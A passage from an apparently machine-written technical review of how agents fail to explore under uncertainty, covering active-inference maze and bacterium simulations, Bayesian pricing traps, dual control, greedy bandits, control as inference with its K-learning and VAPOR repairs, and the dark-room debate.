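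The trap also depends on how much the rat dislikes an empty arm. Schwartenbeck and colleagues measured performance in food pellets, one for the small reward and four for the large one, but the rat's utilities were 2 for the small reward, 4 for the large one and −2 for an empty arm. A rat that cared only about pellets would expect two from the right arm at even odds and one from the left, so it would go right on the first trial even without curiosity.

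### A cue that would settle the question

In a second version of the task, the right arm pays 75 per cent of the time in one context and 25 per cent in the other. The rat does not know the context, but it can check a cue to find out before it chooses an arm. When the context changed at random from trial to trial, the complete agent checked the cue on nearly every trial and went right only if the cue was favourable. When the context was always the 75 per cent one, the agent checked the cue for about the first third of the experiment, then went straight to the right arm.

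Schwartenbeck and colleagues then removed the hidden-state term. The rat had no reason to prefer the cue to its starting place, since it assigned both a utility of zero. It preferred the safe arm throughout, although the context was always good. When the context kept changing, an agent that valued novelty did worse over 100 experiments than one that valued information about hidden states, because nothing it learned in one trial applied to the next. In a stable context, both agents clearly outperformed one that had only preferences.

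Sajid and colleagues compared the separate parts of expected free energy in a similar maze. A mouse starts in the centre and can move twice. One of two upper arms holds cheese, and a black or white cue in the lower arm indicates which. The mouse can't leave an upper arm once it enters, and the correct arm rewards it 98 per cent of the time. It assigns a utility of 6 to finding the cheese, −6 to missing it and zero to everything else. Sajid and colleagues ran 50 trials with each of three agents:

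- The active inference agent went to the cue and then to the arm it indicated on every trial.
- The information-only agent went to the cue and then stayed there or returned to the centre. It had learned where the cheese was but had no reason to collect it.
- The expected-utility agent was equally likely to wait in the centre or visit the cue. If it visited the cue, it then went to the correct arm. If it waited, it might go anywhere on its second move.

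The expected-utility agent could use information well when it had some. It did not seek information because each agent chose among ten fixed plans, and scoring fixed plans by expected utility leaves out the benefit of seeing the cue before choosing an arm. The plans included "cue, then left" and "cue, then right", but not "cue, then whichever arm it indicates".

Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, objects that an expected-utility agent would visit the cue if it compared choosing an arm blind, which gives equal chances of 1 and −1, with checking the cue first, which guarantees a gain of 1. The poor performance in the simulation therefore comes from leaving out both the information term and the contingent plan, and the simulation can't separate their effects.

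Some of the reported behaviour is also hard to derive from expected utility. At even odds, all ten fixed plans have an expected utility of zero, so an indifferent agent should sometimes go straight to an upper arm and stay there. Sajid and colleagues report that none of their agents did so. They attribute this to the mouse's uncertainty about where the cheese is, but uncertainty alone does not make a gamble with an expected utility of zero worse than waiting, which also has an expected utility of zero. Their account of the first trial is also unclear, because in it the utility agent enters the arm without the cheese and then collects a reward.

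Each mouse also started every trial with no memory of earlier ones. The cheese was on the same side in 46 of the 50 trials, so a mouse that could learn would have done well by going to that side every time. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* (Pezzulo and Nolfi, 2019) describes an active inference agent that does remember. It visited the cue for 18 trials, until it was confident about the context, and then went directly to the reward. Pezzulo and Nolfi argue that an agent with no representation of its own uncertainty would skip the cue and miss the reward half the time, at least until it learned by trial and error.

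In *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (2023), a greedy planner reached the reward in 56.75 per cent of runs through a T-maze, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An active inference agent with the same preferred outcome turned round to check the cue first and reached the reward every time.

The same split appears in a maze with continuous positions. Corva built two agents that both initially expect the reward on the same side. The first agent's model has sensor noise that depends on location, so it can foresee that a reading at the cue would be unusually clear. It read the cue, found that the reward was on the other side and crossed the maze. The second agent's model gives every action the same epistemic value. The information term is still there, but it can't affect the choice because it is equal for all actions,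 so the agent chooses by the goal alone. It went to the expected side and stayed there.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) provides a better test of the information term itself. It compares two agents that give up some reward for each observation and then commit to a final choice. One maximises expected reward alone and the other adds expected information gain, but both look equally far ahead and can let a later action depend on an earlier observation. On an 8-by-8 grid task, the agent with the information term succeeded in 66.5 per cent of runs and the reward-only agent in 2.5 per cent. Removing the value on information can therefore greatly reduce success even for an agent that makes contingent plans, if it can't look far enough ahead. According to Cooper and Velasquez, the advantage appears when an agent must choose between several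 kinds of observation.

### Learning what one's own actions do

Unlike the rat and the mouse, which know how to move around their mazes, the bacterium in the simulations of Tschantz and colleagues has to learn the effects of its own movements. It senses only whether it is facing towards or away from a source of food. It can run, which moves it one unit forward, or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. Its preferred observation is that it is facing the food. The successful strategy, known as chemotaxis, is to run when facing the food and tumble otherwise.

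The bacterium starts with random beliefs about how each action will change what it senses, and updates them as it moves. Tschantz and colleagues compared four strategies for choosing actions during learning: goals alone, novelty alone, both together, and random choice. They trained 300 models for each combination of strategy and training length. They then placed each bacterium 400 units from the food, turned off its learning and let it move for 1,000 steps. All four groups used the combined strategy in this test, so any differences came from what they had learned.

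The bacteria trained on goals and novelty together learned to reach the food in the fewest steps. Those trained on novelty alone or at random also improved, but more slowly. The goal-only group hardly improved, however long it trained.

Tschantz and colleagues next allowed 4,000 training steps and counted a bacterium as capable of some chemotaxis if it got more than 50 units closer to the food. Every bacterium from the other three groups passed, but 36 per cent of the goal-only group failed. The results did not change when training lasted 10,000 steps.

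One failed bacterium, picked at random for inspection, tumbled constantly. It believed that when it was facing the food, running was less likely than tumbling to keep it facing that way. It therefore never ran in that situation and never saw evidence against the belief. This is the "bad bootstrap" described earlier, and an unlucky initial belief is enough to start it, even without misleading data.

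A rough calculation shows why about a third of the group might fail. Let $r$ be the bacterium's starting belief that running towards the food will leave it facing the food, and $t$ its starting belief that tumbling will. In reality, running almost always does and tumbling does about half the time. If $r$ is greater than $t$, the bacterium runs and discovers how well running works. If $t$ is greater, it tumbles, and its estimate for tumbling moves towards one half. It then switches to running if $r$ is above one half, but otherwise it goes on tumbling for ever. If the two starting beliefs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability of being trapped is

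$$\int_0^{1/2}(1-r)\,dr=\frac{3}{8},$$

or 37.5 per cent, which is close to the 36 per cent that Tschantz and colleagues found. The calculation assumes that the bacterium always takes the action it rates higher. Their main text describes the choice this way, although their algorithm has the bacterium sample its actions. The fact that 6,000 extra steps rescued nobody fits the main text better, since a bacterium that sampled would sometimes run by accident.

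When Tschantz and colleagues gave one of the failed models to a bacterium that valued both goals and novelty, it eventually escaped the trap. It tumbled for about 900 steps, and tumbling became less novel as the bacterium learned more about it. Running was still unfamiliar, so it eventually had the better total score. The bacterium ran, found that it was still facing the food, and from then on ran because running served its goal.

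The bacteria with the most accurate models were not the best at finding food. Tschantz and colleagues measured accuracy as the divergence between a bacterium's learned probabilities and those it would reach with unlimited data on every action. Bacteria trained on novelty alone or at random had the most accurate models, the combined group came next and the goal-only group was last. But chemotaxis requires little precise knowledge of what happens when a bacterium runs away from the food. The combined group spent much of its training running towards the food and learned more than any other group about the effects of doing so.

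The goal-only group had the least accurate models overall but made the smallest errors when predicting the results of its own chosen actions. A bacterium that always tumbles gets good at predicting the results of tumbling, so, like the rat in the left arm, it can't tell from its prediction errors that it is missing something.

These simulations isolate the effect of novelty more cleanly than the mouse experiment does, because every bacterium looks only one step ahead and there is no cue to plan around. Their main limitation is that Tschantz and colleagues set the balance between goals and novelty by hand, multiplying the goal term by one tenth to keep the two in a similar range. The combined group's speed is therefore evidence only for that mixture, but the goal-only group's failures do not depend on it, provided that the bacteria always take the better-rated action.

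### Learning by accident

Random choices can give an agent information it was not seeking. Schwartenbeck and colleagues call this "accidental" belief updating, and tracked it over 1,000 experiments in which the right arm gave a reward half the time. The curious agent strongly preferred the right arm at first and visited it less as its uncertainty fell. The noisy agent without novelty showed no early preference for the right arm. It visited that arm at a fairly steady rate because its randomness did not depend on how much it still had to learn.

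Random action worked almost as well as curiosity for building an accurate model in the bacterium's world. There are only two actions and two things to sense, so a bacterium that acts at random soon sees every combination. When Tschantz and colleagues repeated the comparison in a much larger world, the bacteria that sought novelty learned considerably more accurate models than the random ones. The test also measures only how near each bacterium gets to the food after training, not where it went during training, so it misses the drawbacks of learning at random.

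A puzzle with many possible rules makes accidental learning slower. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), an agent faces three balls, each red, green or blue, and can look at only one at a time. It has to name the correct colour, which is the colour of the left ball if the centre ball is red, the right ball if the centre is blue, and the centre ball itself if it is green. The agent does not know this rule and starts with 81 candidates. It gets five moves per trial and adopts a rule once the odds in its favour exceed about nine million to one.

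The complete agent values information about hidden states (the colours of the balls it has not seen), about model parameters, and about which of the 81 rules is correct. Friston and colleagues ran 64 games with this agent, and repeated them with the same sequences of balls after removing information terms. The score in the table is correct answers minus incorrect ones.

| Information the agent values | Time to discover the rule | Average score |
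|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, parameters and rules | 19.4 trials on average | 150 |
| Hidden states only | 28.5 trials on average | 89.2 |
| None | Not found within 64 trials in about half the games | 51 |

Removing the terms for parameters and rules delayed discovery in all but five games. A worked example suggests what each term contributes. The complete agent found the rule on trial 18. Without the term for rules, the agent eliminated most candidate rules but could not decide between the last two within 32 trials. When it valued only information about hidden states, two rules were equally plausible at the end, and it had nearly adopted the wrong one on trial 15. With no information terms, it gathered almost no evidence for any rule.

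Curiosity did not make the agent infallible. In one of the 64 games, the complete agent adopted a wrong rule after only six trials.

The agent in the bottom row of the table acts at random, which is different from minimising risk. Friston and colleagues gave their agents flat preferences until the agents had found a rule, so before then no answer was better or worse than any other. Removing the information terms therefore left nothing to guide the agent's choices. The experiment compares a curious agent with a random one, and the random agent still found the rule in about half the games.

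An agent that minimised only risk would do worse. After discovery, the agents assign a utility of 2 to a correct answer, −6 to an incorrect one and zero to giving no answer. Suppose an agent had these preferences from the start. If it believes that an answer is correct with probability $p$, answering is worthwhile only when

$$2p-6(1-p)>0,$$

that is, when $p$ is above 0.75. With all 81 rules equally likely, each ball has a one-in-three chance of being the one that supplies the answer. Even if the agent looks at all three balls, its best guess has a one-in-three chance of being correct if the colours all differ and a two-in-three chance if two of them match. It would stay silent in both cases. If all three balls are the same colour, which happens on one trial in nine, the agent can be certain of the answer. But every candidate rule predicts that same answer, so the feedback can't help the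 agent choose between them. If it always takes the option with the lowest Bayes risk, it will never discover the rule.

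## Does the same failure appear in economics, control theory and reinforcement learning?

In 1952, decades before active inference existed, the statistician Herbert Robbins pointed out that an agent can settle on an inferior option if it always takes the one with the best average so far. Economists studying prices, engineers designing controllers and computer scientists working on reinforcement learning have found versions of the same failure in models with no free energy or preference distributions. In some versions the agent is stuck on an option it wrongly believes is the best, while in others it is stuck on an option it knows cannot be the best.

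### A seller with two possible demand curves

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller that offers a product to one customer after another and can change the price each time. Each customer either buys or doesn't. One of two demand curves describes all the customers, but the seller does not know which. In the main example, the chance of a sale at price $p$ is

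$$\text{curve 0: } 1.4-0.9p,\qquad \text{curve 1: } 0.8-0.3p.$$

The price that maximises expected revenue, which is the price times the chance of a sale, is about 0.78 on curve 0 and 1.33 on curve 1. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy whichever curve is true. Under Bayes' rule, neither a sale nor a refusal at that price changes the seller's belief about which curve is true. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative.

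Their seller is myopic. It charges whatever price has the highest expected revenue from the next customer, averaged over its current belief. If it gives curve 1 a probability of $q$, that price is

$$p(q)=\frac{0.7-0.3q}{0.9-0.6q}.$$

When $q$ is 2/3, the formula gives a price of exactly 1. A seller with that belief charges 1, learns nothing, keeps the belief and charges 1 again.

A seller that starts with a different belief can gradually reach this position. When $q$ is 0.50, it charges 0.92, and the chance of a sale is 57.5 per cent on curve 0 and 52.5 per cent on curve 1. One sale lowers $q$ to 0.48, and one refusal raises it to 0.53. As $q$ rises towards 2/3, the price approaches 1 and the chances of a sale on the two curves get closer, so each customer reveals less than the one before. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with straight demand curves like these, $q$ can never pass 2/3.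 A seller that starts below 2/3 must therefore end up either certain of curve 0 or stuck at 2/3.

If curve 1 is true, the seller can't become certain of curve 0, so it gets stuck every time. If curve 0 is true, it gets stuck with some probability $m$. By Bayes' rule, the average of the seller's possible final beliefs must equal its starting belief $q_0$, so

$$q_0=\tfrac23\big[q_0+(1-q_0)\,m\big]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=\frac{q_0}{2(1-q_0)}.$$

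With even odds at the start, $m$ is one half. The seller finds the best price only if curve 0 is true, and then only half the time.

At a price of 1 the seller earns 0.50 per customer, while the best price would earn 0.54 on curve 0 or 0.53 on curve 1. Averaged over both curves and over the chance of getting stuck, the long-run loss is about 5.2 per cent of ideal revenue. Harrison and colleagues measured the cumulative loss in simulations, in units of the ideal revenue from one customer. It rose from 14.5 after 250 customers to 27.4 after 500, an increase of 12.9, which matches the long-run rate of about 5.2 per cent.

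Unlike the rat in the left arm, which thinks it is in the best place, this seller knows that its price of 1 is not the best on either curve. It charges 1 as a compromise because it can't tell whether to raise or lower the price. A cruder seller that ignored the less likely curve would charge 0.78 or 1.33 and would soon learn which curve is true, because the curves are far apart at both prices. At 1.33, for instance, 20 per cent of customers buy on curve 0 and 40 per cent on curve 1. The myopic seller averages over its beliefs, which gives it the right price for the next customer but also keeps it from learning which curve is true.

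Some pairs of curves have no such trap. In a second example, the curves are S-shaped and cross at 0.95, and the expected revenue has two peaks. As the belief in curve 1 passes 0.54, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The seller never charges a price close to 0.95, so it learns which curve is true without trying to, and its total loss levels off at about four customers' worth of revenue.

Harrison and colleagues offer two remedies for the straight curves. One forbids prices within a set distance of the uninformative price but otherwise leaves the seller myopic. They prove that this keeps the total loss below a constant, however many customers arrive. In their simulations, the loss levelled off at about 40 customers' worth when the forbidden zone extended 0.05 on each side, and at about 7 when it extended 0.20.

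In the other remedy, the seller charges a fixed test price whenever its belief comes near 2/3. With a test price of 0.50 and a well-chosen threshold, the loss after 2,000 customers was 4.1. With a test price of 1, which reveals nothing, the loss was between 113 and 144. At the rate above, the unmodified seller would have lost about 105 by then, so testing at a price of 1 was worse than not testing at all.

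Neither remedy changes the seller's objective. Both work because the designer knows where the curves cross and can steer the seller away from that point. Harrison and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the forbidden zone to a seller with more than two candidate curves. The economist Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that even a seller that plans optimally for the long term can stop learning if it discounts future profits.

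### Acting on a single best estimate

Many pricing systems and controllers estimate the unknown quantity and then act as if the estimate were exact, rather than averaging over their beliefs. This method is called certainty equivalence. The cruder seller uses it and escapes the trap at a price of 1. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) shows that the method has other traps.

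One of their applications is a physician who adjusts the dose of a drug without knowing how strongly patients respond to changes in it. The physician already knows the average result of the standard dose. If $x$ is the departure from that dose, $\theta$ the patients' responsiveness and $\varepsilon$ random variation, the change in a patient's condition is

$$y=\theta x+\varepsilon.$$

At the standard dose $x$ is zero and the result is pure noise, so it carries no information about $\theta$.

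Keskin and Zeevi simulated a problem of this form. The true $\theta$ was 2.5, the noise had a standard deviation of 3, and the decision-maker always set $x$ to 1 less than its latest estimate of $\theta$. If it had known the true $\theta$, it would have chosen 1.5. In 20 per cent of 2,000 runs, the estimate converged to 1, which makes $x$ zero. Those runs were still stuck after 30,000 observations.

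The least-squares estimate after $t$ observations shows how this happens:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s y_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s^2}=\theta+\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s\varepsilon_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s^2}.$$

The sum of $x_s^2$ in the denominator measures how much information the decision-maker has gathered. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the truth if this sum grows without limit, and to 1 if it doesn't. Each observation adds 2.25 to the sum when the estimate is 2.5, but only 0.01 when it is 1.1. An unlucky run of noise can bring the estimate close to 1. New observations then add too little information to correct it, so the next choice of $x$ is also close to zero.

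Tze Leung Lai and Robbins had described a similar failure in 1982, showing that a controller of this kind can get stuck at the highest or lowest setting allowed. Keskin and Zeevi's model has no highest or lowest setting and the failure still occurs, so removing the limits is not enough to prevent it.

Learning succeeds under some conditions. If the decision-maker knows from the start that $\theta$ is above 1.5, it never sets $x$ below 0.5, and its estimate converges to the truth with probability one. Changes in $\theta$ can also help, but only in the right direction. When $\theta$ rose and fell between 2.5 and 4.5, 20 per cent of runs still got stuck, and when it followed a random walk, about 45 per cent did. When $\theta$ drifted steadily away from 1, the estimate tracked it in more than 96 per cent of runs, because the response grew relative to the noise.

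A third way to succeed is to discard old data. Keskin and Zeevi's modified decision-maker keeps the same rule for choosing $x$, but it holds each choice for a while and then makes a new estimate from that period alone, so old data no longer keep the estimate near 1. The closer $x$ is to zero, the longer it holds the choice, so that every estimate uses enough information. In a fixed environment, more than 95 per cent of runs eventually came within 5 per cent of the true value. This decision-maker never departs from its rule to experiment, so an agent can escape incomplete learning by changing only how it estimates.

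### Controllers that act less when they know less

In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the underlying problem, which he called dual control. As Corva recounts, Feldbaum saw that the controller of an uncertain process must both push the process towards a goal and disturb it to find out how it responds. An optimal balance exists in principle, but it is usually impossible to compute in practice.

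A controller that does only the first job can go wrong in a way that the rat does not. Suppose that the state of a machine is $x$, the controller wants it to be zero, and an input $u$ changes it according to

$$x'=x+bu+\varepsilon.$$

The controller does not know the strength $b$ of its own input. It believes that $b$ has mean $\hat b$ and variance $v$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. If the loss is the square of the next state, the expected loss is

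$$\mathbb{E}\big[x'^2\big]=(x+\hat b u)^2+v\,u^2+\sigma^2.$$

The middle term is the penalty for using an input of uncertain strength. Minimising the whole expression gives

$$u=-\frac{\hat b\,x}{\hat b^2+v}.$$

Engineers call this cautious control. A myopic agent that minimises Bayes risk chooses the same input, which shrinks towards zero as uncertainty about $b$ grows. But the controller learns about $b$ only by applying an input. Each observation adds $u^2/\sigma^2$ to the inverse of the variance of $b$, so the controller learns little when the input is small.

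For example, suppose $x$, $\hat b$ and $\sigma^2$ are all 1. A certainty-equivalent controller ignores $v$ and applies an input of −1. The two controllers compare as follows.

| Variance of $b$ before acting | Cautious input | Variance after cautious input | Variance after an input of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −0.10 | 8.26 | 0.90 |
| 99 | −0.01 | 98.03 | 0.99 |

When a controller is most uncertain about its system, it hardly acts and so learns little. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) traces the discovery of this "turn-off phenomenon" to Masanao Aoki's 1967 work and notes that it can prevent learning entirely.

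Caution is the right choice if the controller has only one move left. When the variance is 9, the expected loss is 1.9 for the cautious input and 10 for the forceful one. The forceful controller learns quickly because it ignores this risk. Uncertainty about the right arm of the rat's maze had no effect on that arm's score, but in this control problem uncertainty makes the informative action look worse than its average effect would suggest, which gives the myopic agent more reason to avoid it.

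Control theorists responded to Feldbaum by asking when a controller can safely ignore the second job, probing. Corva gives the classical answer that probing does not help if the controller's actions cannot affect how accurate its later estimates will be. In the standard case, a linear system with known dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the sensors reduce the controller's uncertainty at the same rate whatever it does, and certainty equivalence is optimal. The machine above falls outside this case because the controller does not know $b$.

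Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, extend this reassurance to a wide class of nonlinear systems. They prove a limit on how much a certainty-equivalent controller can lose relative to the optimal policy, based on the largest expected estimation error across all histories. If that error is small, so is the loss. They also give a case where the method is unsuitable. Suppose the controller can learn the true state before it acts, but incurs a penalty for doing so. It already treats its estimate as exact, so it never uses this option, even when the penalty is small and the information is valuable.

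In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an explicit optimal policy for a controller that does both jobs. The system is linear with one input, and an adversary picks the disturbances and the unknown parameters. While data are scarce, the policy adds a random component to the input. Once it has enough data, it drops the randomness and becomes a certainty-equivalent controller. Rantzer treats the effect of the input as the central unknown because, as in the machine above, a controller can't learn this effect without using the input.

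### When the greedy rule is enough

Bandit theory gives the most complete account of which problems contain a trap. The greedy algorithm can get stuck forever if a problem has a decoy, such as the false world in which the rat's left arm is the better one. Slivkins and colleagues look for decoys in several standard families of problems and find them almost everywhere.

In a simple example, a machine has two switches. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the payoff when it is up and subtracts the same amount when it is down. The true amounts are 0.6 and 0.2, so the best setting is both up, for an average payoff of 0.8. An operator who believes that the amounts are 0.2 and −0.2 puts the first switch up and the second down, expecting 0.4. The true average for that setting is also 0.4 (0.6 − 0.2). Because the results fit the false belief, the operator keeps the setting and gets half the best possible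 average payoff.

This is a small linear bandit, a problem in which the payoff is a weighted sum of an option's features. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all linear bandits in a standard discretised form have decoys. The same holds when payoffs follow a polynomial curve, and when the agent knows only that similar options have similar payoffs. So knowing that options are related doesn't usually keep a greedy agent from failing. The earlier example of two levers whose pay rates add up to 1.5 is an exception.

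The seller does not fit this pattern. A price of 1 isn't the best price on either demand curve, so there is no decoy, and an algorithm that acted on the better-fitting curve would succeed. The seller is stuck because it breaks a mild condition that Slivkins and colleagues place on any reasonable algorithm, which is to stop taking an action once the data establish the action's payoff and show that it is inferior. A myopic Bayesian agent can therefore fail on a problem that the greedy algorithm solves.

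Greedy choice does better when circumstances vary on their own. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, as a doctor sees a patient's age and symptoms. The best treatment may differ from one patient to the next, and a doctor who always picks the one that looks best still uses it on different kinds of patient. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if the payoffs are linear and the contexts vary in enough directions, the results determine every weight and rule out every decoy.

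The variation can be very small. Earlier studies had added random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each context and found that the greedy algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}.$$

The average regret per round then falls to zero, although the total is larger when the natural variation is weaker.

Variation among patients doesn't help when one treatment has an unknown weight that affects no other treatment and nothing about the patients changes how that treatment appears. The doctor can then learn the treatment's value only by prescribing it, and is in the same position as the rat. Slivkins and colleagues also find decoys for almost all contextual problems in which the agent knows only that similar cases have similar payoffs, because the agent can then learn little about distant cases from results in one region. They report large experiments in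 which greedy choice did well on some problems, while others clearly needed exploration.

A greedy agent can also do well when a very large number of options are close to the best. It can abandon several after unlucky results and still settle on one that is nearly optimal. The loss from incomplete learning depends on how much better the neglected options are.

### One unknown action among familiar ones

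In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward, often over long sequences. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) gives the standard account of a popular approach called control as inference. This approach introduces a yes-or-no variable for whether each action is optimal and makes a yes more probable when the reward is higher. The agent then works out which actions are probable, assuming that every answer is yes. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues describe this as a risk-only objective.

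O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that the approach leaves out the agent's uncertainty about its own model. They show this with a problem that has $N$ actions and no sequences at all:

- Action 1 always pays 1.
- Action 2 always pays 2 or always pays −2, and the agent thinks these equally likely.
- Every other action pays very slightly less than 1.

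Trying action 2 once shows the agent which action is better. The expected payoff in that round is 0 instead of 1, but the agent gains an average of 0.5 in every later round. With more than three rounds to play, the agent should try it. An agent that always minimised Bayes risk for the current round would take action 1 forever.

Control as inference chooses at random by the same rule as the rat, with $\beta$ in place of $\kappa$ (a larger value means less randomness):

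$$\pi(a)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(a)]}.$$

Here $r(a)$ is the average payoff of action $a$. Action 2 has a weight of 1, and each of the other actions has a weight of about $e^{\beta}$. The agent therefore takes, on average, about

$$1+(N-1)\,e^{\beta}$$

rounds to try action 2 for the first time. With ten actions and $\beta=5$, that is more than 1,300 rounds. Setting $\beta$ to zero reduces the wait to ten rounds, but the agent then chooses entirely at random and can't use what it learns.

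O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the average regret of several methods as the number of actions, $N$, grew. The best possible agent has a regret of 1.5, however many actions there are. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if it were real, has a regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm based on control as inference, grows in proportion to $N$ even with the most favourable $\beta$.

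Each extra familiar action makes the agent less likely to try action 2, because it reaches action 2 only by chance. Adding familiar actions should not make an unknown one harder to investigate. The failure is milder than the rat's in one respect, since an agent that chooses at random eventually tries everything, but in problems with many steps this can take impractically long.

A test called DeepSea shows this. The agent starts at the top left of a square grid with $N$ rows and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent finds it only by moving right every time. An agent that picks directions at random needs about $2^N$ attempts, or roughly a million for a grid with 20 rows. In experiments by O'Donoghue and colleagues, soft Q-learning scaled poorly to larger grids, while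 methods that tracked uncertainty scaled well. The same was true when the agents used neural networks.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also acknowledge that algorithms based on control as inference do extremely well on many tasks. Finding the reward is not the hard part of these tasks, so ordinary randomness gives the agent enough experience to learn from.

### Putting the uncertainty back

The repair that O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend is K-learning, which O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, had introduced two years earlier. In the one-step problem it changes only the order of two operations. Control as inference averages the possible payoffs and then takes the exponential. K-learning takes the exponential of each possible payoff and then averages:

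$$e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(a)]}\quad\text{becomes}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta\,r(a)}\big].$$

The two expressions are equal for an action whose average payoff the agent knows. For action 2 with $\beta=5$, the first is 1, but the second is the average of $e^{10}$ and $e^{-10}$, or about 11,000. With ten actions, using the second expression instead of the first raises the chance that the agent tries action 2 on the first round from less than 0.1 per cent to 89 per cent.

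The extra weight disappears once the agent has tried the action and knows its average reward. Unlike KL risk, K-learning does not favour an action just because its results are random, since $r(a)$ is the average reward rather than a single result. A lever with a known average reward gets no extra weight, however unpredictable each pull is.

In longer problems the exact average is too hard to compute, so K-learning adds a bonus to the expected reward of each action in each state:

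$$\frac{\sigma^2\beta}{2n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, $\sigma$ is a constant, and the algorithm adjusts $\beta$ on a set schedule. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the agent eventually takes every action that has any chance of being optimal. K-learning's average regret is at most 2.2 on the problem with one unknown action.

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, show that an agent can account for its uncertainty and still explore badly. Their example is a chain of $L$ states. At each state the agent can leave with zero reward or move right for a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and one visit reveals which.

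An agent that minimised Bayes risk one attempt at a time would leave at once, because the expected reward at the end is zero and getting there incurs a penalty. Soft Q-learning leaves with probability one half at every state, so it needs about $2^L$ attempts to reach the end. Tarbouriech and colleagues also consider an agent that takes each action with the true probability, given its beliefs, that the action is optimal. That agent also leaves with probability one half at every state, so it takes just as long.

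The second agent can move right a few times and then leave, which is wrong whichever reward is real. Moving right makes sense only if the reward at the end is 1, and in that case the agent should go all the way. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore ask how likely an action is to be optimal, given that the best plan would have brought the agent to its present state. With this rule, an agent that has moved right once must keep going, and it reaches the end within two attempts on average. Thompson sampling has the same effect if the agent acts on one sampled world for a whole attempt.

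Computing these probabilities exactly is usually impossible, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method they call VAPOR. Let $\lambda(s,a)$ be the probability that a plan visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $\sigma(s,a)$ be the agent's uncertainty about the average reward for doing so. VAPOR chooses the plan that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]+\sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\ln\lambda(s,a)}\Big),$$

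summed over every step of the attempt. The first term in the brackets is expected reward. The second draws the agent towards rewards that it is unsure of, and it vanishes when $\sigma$ is zero. On the chain, VAPOR goes straight to the end on the first attempt.

Under standard assumptions about the agent's prior, Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that VAPOR's average regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step approaches zero. In their DeepSea experiments, VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. They also tested a simplified version with neural networks on 57 Atari video games. It reached the peak score of a standard agent after about half as much play, and the peak score of the same agent with added randomness after about two-thirds as much. The simplified version adds a bonus for uncertainty and concentrates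 the agent's randomness on actions it is unsure about, so the comparison with the standard agent does not measure the effect of the bonus alone.

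## Can different preferences keep a risk-only agent exploring?

The rat is content with a small reward and dislikes an empty arm, so these preferences may explain why it stays in the left arm. An agent that wanted variety, or expected an eventful life, might leave a safe option even if it minimised only risk. Researchers have debated a version of this idea for more than a decade, while trying to explain why animals that avoid surprise don't shut themselves in dark rooms.

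### The dark room

According to the free-energy principle, the theory behind active inference, living things act to keep their sensations unsurprising. Critics objected that nothing is less surprising than a dark, silent room, so an animal that followed the principle should find one and stay there, yet real animals play and explore.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston answers that surprise depends on what the animal expects. Someone who arrives at a football match and finds the ground empty is surprised, even though the signal they receive is very steady. Darkness is normal for species that evolved to live in caves, but animals that expect a stimulating world would find a dark room surprising and leave.

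For example, suppose an animal expects light nine moments in ten. A dark room has an entropy of zero, but each dark moment has a surprise of $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30 nats. A place that is light nine moments in ten is harder to predict, yet its average surprise is only 0.33 nats. If the animal's expectation is fixed, this average surprise equals the Bayes risk, so Friston is in effect saying that dark rooms have a high Bayes risk for most animals.

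Thornton objects that almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some set of expectations. He imagines four camera robots that see a pink blob at a football stadium. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge, one does nothing, one wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and one recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. All four reduce surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. Friston replies that evolution selects the expectations, and that only one model has the lowest average surprise in a given environment. Clark accepts much of this but worries that the theory is "a little bit too accommodating".

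Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), renewed the objection against predictive processing, the view that the mind's core aim is to minimise its prediction errors. They argue that hunger would not drive such a mind out of the room, because hunger predictably worsens until the person dies. They also reject the reply that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms. They compare it with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. Noam Chomsky had answered that such explanations are either false or so flexible that they explain nothing.

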